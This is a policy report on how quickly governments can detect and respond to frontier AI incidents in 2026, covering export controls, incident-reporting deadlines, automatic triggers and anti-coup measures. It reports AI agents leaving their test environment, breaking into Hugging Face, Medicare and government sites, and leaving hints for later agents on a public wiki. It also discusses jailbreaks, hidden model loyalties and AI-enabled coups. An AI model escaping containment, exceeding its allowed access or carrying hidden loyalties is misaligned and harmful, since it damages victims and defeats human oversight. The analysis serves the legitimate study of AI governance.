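At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department, which administers export controls on commercial technology. The order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that it did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic switched the models off for everyone to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not check every customer's nationality.

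The order cited national security but gave no details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it had seen the method find only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had an interest in playing down the danger. The government gave it only spoken evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

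Eighteen days later, on 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that it would begin restoring access the next day. The announcement did not explain why the department had lifted the controls.

This case is the clearest evidence that a government can act as fast as a developer. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, yet the company obeyed the order the same day. Officials did not need a new law, a court order or Anthropic's consent. If Fable 5 had been about to cause a disaster and officials had found out early enough, the government would easily have responded in time.

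The order suspending Fable 5 also gave a few officials more power, because nobody outside the executive branch had to approve it or see the evidence. The courts could have done little in the 18 days the suspension lasted. Judge Lin's final ruling on the Pentagon dispute came 181 days after Trump's order, ten times as long. A department that can impose such a suspension without publishing its evidence could threaten a company just before an important launch, and the company might give in rather than wait for a judge.

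Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a transparent and fair procedure based on technical facts. A more precise order might have done less damage. The order was meant to keep foreigners from using a model, but it also cut off American users, including any who were using the model to repair their own software.

### Chips and European law

Export controls on advanced chips are an older example of state power over AI. Chesterman considers them proof that Washington can limit other countries' access to the computing power needed for frontier models. They take longer to have an effect than the Fable 5 order did, because withholding chips can hinder the training of future models but does not stop models that are already running.

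A government can also decide not to use such a power. In January 2025, the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration refused to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, while keeping controls on chips. About 17 months later, it used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this an escalation. A letter that takes effect on arrival gives a company no time to prepare, unlike a general rule it can read in advance.

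The European Commission, by contrast, has detailed rules but little experience enforcing them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to use its AI Act powers over general-purpose models, which range from binding requests for information to a ban from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million.

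A binding request for information could make the Commission less dependent on what companies choose to disclose, because companies can be fined for false or incomplete answers. But officials have to know what to ask, and even an honest answer can be incomplete. OpenAI did not know for weeks that its agents had broken into Medicare's portal, so its answer to a question in July could have left the breach out. The Commission's small AI safety unit also has to understand the answers it gets. And if the act's research exemption covers incidents like the Hugging Face attack, the Commission may lack the power to investigate some of the most serious ones.

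### Who has which resources

Control over computing power could give a few companies a lasting advantage. In November 2026, the UN rights chief, Volker Türk, said that five technology companies owned more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. The Straits Times' *AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way*, an AFP report on his speech, gives no source for the figure and does not name the five. If the figure is right, governments and everyone else together own less than 30%. The five owners are unlikely to be the five leading AI developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power.

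Concentration also makes companies easier for some governments to control, because a state with authority over the owners has only a few of them to deal with. Chesterman notes that the most important parts of the AI supply chain belong to a few firms in a few jurisdictions. Most governments have authority over these firms only within their own markets.

| Resource | Frontier developers | US government | Other governments |
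|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Test their models first, but can miss what their own agents do and may not see how armies use their models | Can test models before release if the developer agrees | Depend largely on companies' reports; Britain's AISI also tests new models |
| Capability | Build the best models and choose early users | Has armed forces and intelligence agencies, but buys its best AI | Mostly buy AI from American companies |
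| Legal authority | Can refuse contract terms and sue | Can exclude suppliers, restrict exports and suspend access | Can fine companies or block models in their own markets |
| Willingness to use it | Anthropic refused two military uses but obeyed the Fable 5 order at once | Acted quickly against one company, but Congress has passed no general safety law | The EU has a law but postponed some of its main duties |

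### Overpowered or unwilling

Companies may make so many of the decisions because governments are too weak to stop them, or because governments prefer not to stop them. The US cases from 2026 fit the second explanation better. Anthropic obeyed the Fable 5 order within hours. It refused to change its contract, but it could not stop the department from excluding the company. The government's one clear defeat came from a court, which is also part of the state. When companies decided alone, the government had either left the choice to them or signed an agreement giving it to them.

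Some American authorities are more reluctant than others. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, Broadband Breakfast reports, and OpenAI called the suit unfair. The federal government used its strongest measures to demand fewer restrictions on military use and to deny foreigners access to two models. It was much less interested in making companies report incidents. Its quick action in those disputes is therefore limited evidence that it would act as fast to protect the public from a dangerous model.

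A government's unwillingness to regulate AI companies can result from those companies' power. Chesterman argues that AI companies have made large parts of the economy dependent on their success. A president who expects a strict rule to cause a stock market crash may decide against it without any company asking. To outsiders, this looks the same as sincere opposition to regulation. The government might have ended the Fable 5 suspension because of commercial pressure or because the danger had turned out to be small, so the case does not show whether company power was the cause.

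Governments also can't act on events they don't know about. Görgen reports that the US sites OpenAI's agents accessed in mid-2026 included those of the Commerce Department and the financial regulator, the SEC. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered the intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed. The Commerce Department had shut down one company's model in an evening, but it could not use its legal powers against another company's agents on its own website if it did not know they were there.

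Weakness is a better explanation for most other countries. Australia needed OpenAI's records to learn what happened to Medicare's portal. During the Fable 5 suspension, any British ministry or Indian hospital that used the model lost access because of a decision made in Washington, in which neither country had a say. These countries could lose power to the US government as well as to American companies. Sharma and Monalisa argue in an opinion article for The Indian Express that governments increasingly exercise their authority through privately built systems. This dependence is a bigger problem when another country can switch those systems off.

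How long these advantages last depends partly on competition. The Pentagon could plan to replace Claude within about seven months because other companies had models that were good enough. Its position would have been much weaker against a developer whose rivals were years behind, as in the scenarios where a lead in AI keeps growing. Anthropic's control over who can use abilities like those of Mythos also weakens once an open-weight model matches them. The Commerce Department's advantage may last longer, because no competitor can take it away. The department can suspend another model in the same way unless Congress or a court limits its use of export controls.

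## Policies that would make public authorities respond faster

How much a policy helps depends on which stage of the response it shortens. Stronger legal powers, for example, would not have helped the US Commerce Department notice that OpenAI's agents were on its website. Most of the policies aimed at AI are too new to have a track record.

| Stage | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
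| Detection | Independent safety audits | Illinois passed a law in 2026 |
| Detection | Outside evaluators inside AI companies | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised them |
| Notice | Deadlines for reporting AI incidents | In force in California and the EU; New York's starts in January 2027 |
| Decision | Automatic halts in financial markets | Exchanges have used them for decades |
| Decision | Automatic responses to AI emergencies | Proposal |
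| Decision | Cabinet committee on AI | Britain announced one in November 2026 |
| Decision | US-China channel for AI incidents | The US announced it in September 2026 |
| Execution | Faster adoption of AI by government | Under way in places, with little evidence on results |
| Execution | Standby teams of AI experts | Proposal |

### Detection: seeing what happens inside the companies

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the law to make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover what its model had done to Medicare's portal, and this proposal addresses that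 delay more directly than any reporting deadline. The company was under heavy criticism when it proposed the rule, which would also bind its competitors.

Monitoring saves time only if someone acts on the warnings. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in his lawsuit that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left their test environment before they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI replies that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

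Independent audits could show whether a company's monitoring works. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have required annual audits, and SB 53, the compromise that followed, left them out. In 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside safety auditors (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). Annual audits are still a slow way to find incidents, because if incidents happen at random times, the next audit is six months away on average.

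The scope of an audit also matters. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to the period from 26 June to 13 July when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. The Medicare breach happened on 18 June, eight days before the period they could examine. An auditor with a legal right to choose the dates might have found the breach.

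An evaluator working inside an AI company could notice an incident while it is happening. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting such embedded evaluators from outside organisations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (September 2026). Either company could withdraw its promise. The evaluators would also need AI tools. The agents in the Hugging Face case exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which would take one person about 31 working weeks to read at one a minute. If evaluators may report only to the company's managers, incidents would be detected faster, but public authorities would not learn of them any sooner.

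Authorities can also learn about problems from employees. The European Commission's AI Office has an anonymous reporting tool for people with inside knowledge of a general-purpose model's developer. The office can ask them further questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the public has a separate complaints tool, but it requires a name and does not cover developers' duties for general-purpose models. Members of the public therefore can't use it to report a developer they suspect of hiding an incident. California, however, lets members of the public report critical safety incidents.

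Outsiders sometimes see an incident first. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents. In some cases they also tried to exploit flaws in the site. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The website was public and the agents made about 277 edits a day, but the incident did not become publicly known until September.

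Potential victims can also detect attacks themselves. KQED reports that Hugging Face spotted the intrusion and shut it down without help, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. Public bodies with equally good monitoring would depend less on what AI companies find out and choose to share. Australia's Medicare agency might never have noticed its breach, so better monitoring would mean improving old systems as well as writing rules for new ones.

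### Notice: what a deadline can save

California, New York and the EU now set deadlines for AI developers to report serious incidents. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of California's law, and the law firm Wiley summarises New York's RAISE Act in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires a report "without undue delay". According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the EU's voluntary code of practice sets limits of two to 15 days, depending on severity, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The limit is two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cyber security breach.

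The last two columns of the table apply each deadline to the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had logged by 12 August and reported to the Australian government on 10 September.

| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts | Latest date for a report | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | 27 August | 14 |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cyber security breach | The developer becomes aware of it | 17 August | 24 |
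| New York | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe so | 15 August | 26 |

Under New York's deadline, the government would have learned of the breach 58 days after it happened instead of 84. None of these rules could have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI knew about it, and even a one-hour deadline would not have helped if the company had never searched its records.

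These time savings assume that Australia had the same deadline and that the breach counted as a reportable incident. New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, and it requires reports to go to a new office in the state's financial regulator, which can decide whether to share them with other agencies. A deadline also makes little difference when a company discloses an incident promptly anyway, as OpenAI did when it announced its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after tracing it.

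Both states also require developers to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours about incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The bigger weakness in the American laws is their definition of a "critical safety incident". California, New York and Illinois use the same one. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if three conditions hold:

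- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer.
- It does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.
- The incident demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The Hugging Face attack arguably met the condition about the test, because OpenAI had not designed the test to make its agents attack a real company. It is less clear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely used every available means. Arnold and Llerena think the condition about catastrophe is the hardest to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. California's emergency office agreed that the law did not require a report. Its deputy director told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

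Arnold and Llerena object to rules under which a developer has to understand an incident before it knows whether to report it, because reports are meant to help people understand incidents. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and security failures, even when no harm has occurred. Regulators could adjust the list and demand further details. Engineers still dealing with an incident would only need to send a simple notice, and less urgent matters could wait for a regular report.

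The EU already allows an incomplete first report. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that developers should report what they know and record what is missing. OpenAI delayed its email about Medicare because it wanted more facts, and this approach would have removed that reason for waiting.

The EU's rules have a mixed record so far. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before making them public, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. OpenAI filed a report on the German website, although the Commission would not say when, but it filed no formal report on the RubyGems security incident. The law does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU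 AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

The AI Office has been quick to use another power. It issued its first binding requests for information on 29 August, 27 days after its enforcement powers began, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concerned safety and security. If the answers are not good enough, the office can test a model itself.

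Wider definitions of a reportable incident would give authorities more information, but also more reports to read. Bonta counts 80 known incidents at OpenAI. If each took 12 weeks to resolve, the EU's schedule would require a first report, three updates and a final report for each, or 400 documents in total. The Commission's safety unit of about 40 people would have to pick out the few that need an immediate response.

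Britain plans a 24-hour deadline that would apply to victims of cyber attacks rather than AI developers. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers essential services such as health, energy and water, along with data centres and companies that run IT systems for others. The bill would not automatically cover government services such as the Department for Work and Pensions, and ministers have promised only to review whether it should.

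### Decision: settling the response in advance

Financial markets used trigger rules long before AI became a concern, so they offer the best historical test of settling a response in advance.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of them within the next 20, too quickly for any regulator to hold a meeting. At 2:45 p.m., an automatic system at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds, and the future's price began to recover when trading resumed. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the joint report by the two US market regulators, also reports that many individual shares kept falling because the pause did not cover them.

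Five weeks later, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a rule that would halt trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. The regulators had been far too slow to stop the crash, but they were able to prepare an automatic response for the next one. This suggests that a public authority need not make decisions at machine speed if it can prepare a simple action for a machine to carry out.

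The run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 required more judgement. The bank announced large losses on Wednesday 8 March. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday, about a quarter of its deposits, and had asked for another $100 billion by Friday morning, when regulators closed the bank. On Sunday the government guaranteed all the bank's deposits, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, announced emergency loans for other banks. In the run on Washington Mutual in 2008, customers took ten days to withdraw less than $17 billion.

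Officials acted within four days because they already had the necessary powers. The guarantee still needed the approval of the boards of two independent bodies and the Treasury secretary, who had to consult the president. All of them agreed over a weekend, so several bodies can check a decision without making it slow, provided everyone knows in advance who has to agree. The weekend helped because banks were shut and customers could not withdraw more money. A run that started on a Monday would have given officials less time.

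The earlier stages were much slower. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors saw the bank's weaknesses but did not force it to fix them soon enough. The government used emergency powers to save the depositors, but earlier action might have saved the bank too.

AI could make such crises even faster. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024) that banks will use AI to decide how to react when markets come under stress. Each bank must then choose whether to keep lending or pull out, and the first to pull out loses least. AI systems with similar data may reach the same conclusion almost at once. A crisis that once took days or weeks could then take minutes or hours, while officials were still collecting figures from the banks.

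Danielsson and Uthemann want financial authorities to have AI systems with direct links to those of the banks. A central bank could query the banks' systems to find out how they would respond to a shock and whether they would all sell at once. Emergency loans could also become available automatically under conditions set in advance. These measures would shorten detection, decision and execution. But serious financial crises are rare, so the authority's AI would have few examples to learn from. Banks might also take greater risks if they knew exactly when the central bank would rescue them.

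Rules of this kind are harder to write for AI than for share prices, which are public and whose falls are easy to measure. RAND found no comparable threshold for an AI system's escape from human control. A narrow rule would be more practical. For example, a regulator could require a company to pause a test automatically when an agent contacts a server outside the test environment. No government appears to have adopted such a rule.

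Authorities can sometimes act under existing law, but not as fast as in the Silicon Valley Bank rescue. Bonta's lawsuit relies on California's ordinary laws on public nuisance and unfair competition. He filed it 123 days after Hugging Face announced the attack, and a court still has to hear the case. By contrast, a bank regulator can close a failing bank and defend the decision in court afterwards.

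Britain's new cabinet committee on AI is meant to improve coordination between ministers. Andy Burnham, who announced it on 30 November and will chair it, says it will deal with both the benefits and the risks of AI. It could help if ministers use it to agree who can order a shutdown and on what evidence. But a committee adds no legal powers, and if it meets on a fixed schedule, urgent decisions could be delayed until the next meeting.

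Countries may also need to decide quickly whether another country's AI has attacked them on purpose. On 25 September, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, a quick explanation from the US government could prevent retaliation, but only if the company had noticed the break-in and reported it. Both governments also have to answer when contacted. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

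### Execution: closing the adoption gap

A government that has decided what to do may still lack the tools or staff to do it. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, written for Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the US government is falling behind companies in its use of AI. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to relate to AI, and public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts.

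These figures are indirect evidence about response times. A job advertisement does not show whether an agency uses AI well, and the British office trials found that even widespread use may save little time. Adoption also appeared to be speeding up, as civilian agencies disclosed more than twice as many AI uses in 2024 as in 2023.

Vaintrob expects the gap to grow because most of its causes are likely to persist. Government agencies have old computer systems, complicated purchasing rules and too few technical experts, and their staff take a risk when they try something new but gain little if it works. Companies face competitors and often get new models earlier. A fixed delay also becomes more harmful over time. Suppose the length of tasks the latest models can do doubles every four months, and a ministry's models are always two years old. When the latest models can do 64-hour tasks, the ministry's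 can do one-hour tasks. Four months later, the figures are 128 hours and two hours.

Vaintrob recommends letting agencies rely on each other's approvals of AI products. She also recommends that the government pay technical staff more, make its data easier to use and build its own capacity to test models. She would prioritize agencies such as CISA because they would handle many AI emergencies. She wants the officials who regulate AI companies to have different incentives from the officials who buy from those companies, so that a useful supplier does not escape scrutiny.

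Governments have tried some of these policies. In January 2026, the Pentagon ordered that new AI models be in use within 30 days of their public release, according to *The 30-Day problem*, a blog post by Enow, a master's student at Oxford. Ordinary federal contracts can take two years. In July, Britain launched an AI taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, to put the technology at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, 2026). Neither initiative has yet been shown to shorten the response to an emergency.

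Vaintrob also worries about adopting AI too hastily. An agency could deploy an unreliable system, give a company access to sensitive data or become too dependent on its supplier to regulate it. Other countries might see rapid adoption as a threat and speed up their own. But a government that neglects AI for years may also end up adopting it hastily, in a crisis, with less experience and less time for testing. She therefore favors adopting AI steadily, starting now.

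Two of her proposals are meant to help if government stays slow. Teams of outside AI experts could stand ready to join an agency at short notice, with tested tools and procedures. If the federal government became too weak to respond at all, independent auditors, other governments and the companies themselves could take over some of its work on AI safety. Standby teams would speed up execution without permanently increasing staff. But outsiders who took over public functions would gain power that voters never gave them, which is one of the outcomes faster government is supposed to prevent.

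### Delay as a safeguard

The main objection to these policies is that delay often protects people from their governments. While a minister waits for a parliamentary vote, opponents can organise, journalists can investigate and a court can hear from the people the decision would harm. An order that takes effect within hours, as the Fable 5 suspension did, leaves no time for these checks.

Faster tools can also shift power within the state. If the executive branch uses AI to prepare orders in an hour while courts and parliaments work as slowly as before, more of its decisions will take effect before anyone can challenge them. Federal AI contracts are concentrated in the Defense Department, which shows how uneven adoption can be. Vaintrob warns that the branches and agencies that adopt AI first could take on more responsibility because they can handle more work, even if nobody intends to change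 the balance of power.

Slow deliberation can also improve a decision. Enow says China's COVID-tracking apps wrongly confined millions of people to lockdown and were hard to challenge because nobody independent could review them. She contrasts this with the EU's long debate on the AI Act, which dealt with bias, transparency and accountability. But long debate doesn't guarantee a good law, as the act's exemption for research suggests.

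False alarms are the main practical danger of automatic responses. Suppose a department's monitoring system examines 10,000 suspicious events a year, of which two are serious attacks. It detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless events. That produces about 50 false alarms a year and fewer than two real ones. If every alarm took the department's websites offline for a day, they would be down for about 52 days a year, almost always because of a false alarm. The system would therefore be unfit to shut anything down by itself, even though it would look very accurate in a test.

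An automatic rule can cause the event it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading when the main index fell by 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days. The regulator then suspended the rule, concluding that it had encouraged investors to sell before the market shut. The five-second pause in Chicago would have done far less damage if it had been unnecessary, because trading could resume almost at once.

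Supporters of faster government reply that a narrower trigger reduces false alarms. If the department in the example required a second warning from an independent system of the same quality, it would have about one false alarm every four years. But it would catch only 81% of attacks instead of 90%, and two systems that use the same data are seldom fully independent. Narrow triggers therefore suit actions that would do a lot of harm if taken by mistake. A single warning may be enough for a brief pause that is easy to reverse and gives people time to decide what to do next.

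Expiry dates can limit emergency powers. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers can therefore act first but must seek consent soon afterwards. An expiry date is much weaker when the person who uses the power can also renew it. In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it, and the emergency President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force 45 years later.

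Review after the event works best when the law requires it. After the Silicon Valley Bank guarantee, US law required the GAO, Congress's auditor, to examine the decision. The Commerce Department faced no comparable published review of the Fable 5 order. A law could require officials to publish their reasons within a set period, or to show them to a judge in private if they are secret. Officials who expect a review have a reason to check their evidence before they act, although a review cannot give a company back the customers it lost.

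Enow suggests that parliaments could set limits and let standing expert bodies make quick technical decisions within them, subject to audit and review. The experts would need enough independence to disagree with both ministers and AI companies. Such experts could be hard to find, since many work for those companies or may want to later.

Courts and parliaments could also become faster. Vaintrob describes AI tools that would check whether a proposed law conflicts with existing ones, find possible compromises and bring evidence of waste or corruption to congressional committees. Such tools could help a legislature keep up with a faster executive, but not if its members are as divided over whether to act as Congress was on the safety-testing bill.

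## Policies that would spread power or slow the pace

A government can safely take longer to respond if nobody gets far enough ahead in AI to exploit the delay, or if dangerous capabilities arrive later. Some policies are therefore meant to stop anyone from gaining a decisive lead, while others would slow AI development to give governments more time to decide.

### Remedies against a coup

Forethought researchers have described how AI could enable a coup and proposed ways to prevent one. They worry about AI that openly obeys one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

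| Remedy | Danger it addresses | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup | All three | Developers, or legislatures that require it |
| Divide control of military AI between several people | AI that openly obeys one leader | Armed forces and legislatures |
| Forbid officials to use government AI for party purposes | AI that openly obeys one leader | Legislatures and government departments |
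| Audit models for hidden loyalties | Hidden loyalties | Developers and independent auditors |
| Buy military AI from several independent developers | Hidden loyalties | Defence ministries |
| Share the best AI with several parties | Exclusive access | Developers, or governments that require it |

Developers can put the first rule into a model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave and guides its training. For military AI, Forethought suggests passing orders through several officials or requiring several senior ones to approve them, perhaps with a veto for judges. A president would then need other people's agreement to send robot soldiers to surround parliament. It is harder to decide what military AI should do after a disputed election, when two people claim to be president and lawyers for each say the law supports their claim.

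Contracts can also limit what officials do with AI. Forethought argues that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic partly supports this, because Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. Such terms protect the public only if every company that could replace the first supplier insists on similar limits.

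Forethought cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. The teams that could examine the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not. Developers can also make a hidden loyalty harder to plant by dividing the work between separate teams, having a second person review all code, and recording a digital fingerprint of the finished model so that later tampering can be detected. These rules have to apply to senior executives, who are best placed to plant a loyalty and to demand an exception for themselves.

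Buying from several suppliers gives less protection than it seems. If one of an army's three suppliers has planted a hidden loyalty in its machines, a third of the army's machines will still obey the plotters. Small forces carried out the coups in Dahomey and Ghana, which suggests that a third could be more than enough if the rest of the army stayed out of it. The suppliers may also be less independent than they look, since all three could have used the same company's AI to develop their products.

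A leader who wanted to seize power would try to remove these safeguards first. Forethought replies that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control, and that many leaders would attempt a coup only if an easy opportunity arose. This is a good answer for opportunists, but a weaker one for a determined head of government whose party controls the legislature.

### Letting defenders go first

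Forethought recommends differential access to AI with powerful hacking abilities, which means using it to strengthen the defences of AI companies, governments and essential infrastructure before releasing it to the public.

Suppose a company gives water utilities access to such a model three months before releasing it, and open-weight models match it four months after the release. The utilities then have seven months to find and fix flaws. If a full fix takes 43 days, the median for flaws on the US government's list, they have time to fix anything they find in the first five and a half months. Early access doesn't help a utility that has nobody to install the fixes.

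Early users also need supervision, because searching for flaws to repair looks much like searching for flaws to exploit. Forethought recommends that several people, with help from AI, monitor these users.

Whoever chooses a model's early users has considerable power, as Anthropic did when it chose them for Mythos Preview. A government in that position may favour its own country. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the White House seems to have made the decision alone, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). Britain had no vote, although its hospitals need protection as much as American ones do.

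Forethought recommends sharing AI that is good at planning and strategy much more widely, ideally with the public. If that is too dangerous, it recommends giving access to many people inside the AI company, the company's auditors, and both the executive and the legislature. A parliamentary committee with AI as good as the government's would have a better chance of spotting a clause that quietly removes one of its powers.

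### One AI project or several

A government could merge the leading companies' work into a single project and run it jointly with them. With no domestic competitor, the project could stop to fix a safety problem without losing customers. Officials would see test results as they came in. Spies would also have fewer targets. If each of five companies independently had a 5% chance per year of losing its best model to a foreign intelligence service, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 23%, compared with 5% for a single project with the same security.

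However, Forethought thinks a coup is significantly more likely when only one project is at the frontier, because whoever controlled it would have exclusive access to the best AI. An army could no longer buy from several independent developers, and auditors could no longer use a rival company's equally good AI to look for hidden loyalties. Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks, and to prepare safeguards against a coup before they centralise.

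The events of 2026 support arguments for both a single project and several. OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations while the company was racing its competitors, and a single project would have less reason to hurry. But the executive branch suspended Fable 5 without publishing its evidence, and a court found that it had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. Giving the executive a monopoly on frontier AI would remove an important check, since Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms only because it was a separate company. The case for several projects is stronger as long as governments can make all of them meet the same safety rules.

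### Calls for a slower pace

Companies could also agree to slow down together. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed an early scheme in which developers would pause when a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, AI company employees revived the idea of a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September Anthropic's chief executive adopted the phrase.

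In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that he had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of that time. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, though he gives no calculation for that period.

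The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes a plan that begins with letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Next, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, because competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back products. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. According to the article, the co-founder also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that the United States keeps its lead during a slowdown.

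The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support on the day the essay appeared, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, had objected to a slowdown two days earlier.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out principles for a law. Most concern testing and disclosure, but two would directly affect the pace of AI development. A company with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could also block a model's training or use if its capabilities had outgrown its safeguards. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei does not say where the thresholds should lie. He still rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

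Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days, which should give its researchers time to study a new model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). But OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover what its model had done to Medicare's portal. A 60-day wait would have been just long enough to include that discovery, while a 14-day wait could have ended about six weeks before it.

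Critics disagree about whether these proposals are too weak or too strong. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI says that nothing in them would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be. Official approval might then make dangerous work look respectable. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* raises the opposite concern, that new companies could not afford to comply and established ones would be left without competition. Amodei would apply the rules only to frontier companies, which partly answers this objection, but a newcomer would still face the full cost just as it became a serious rival.

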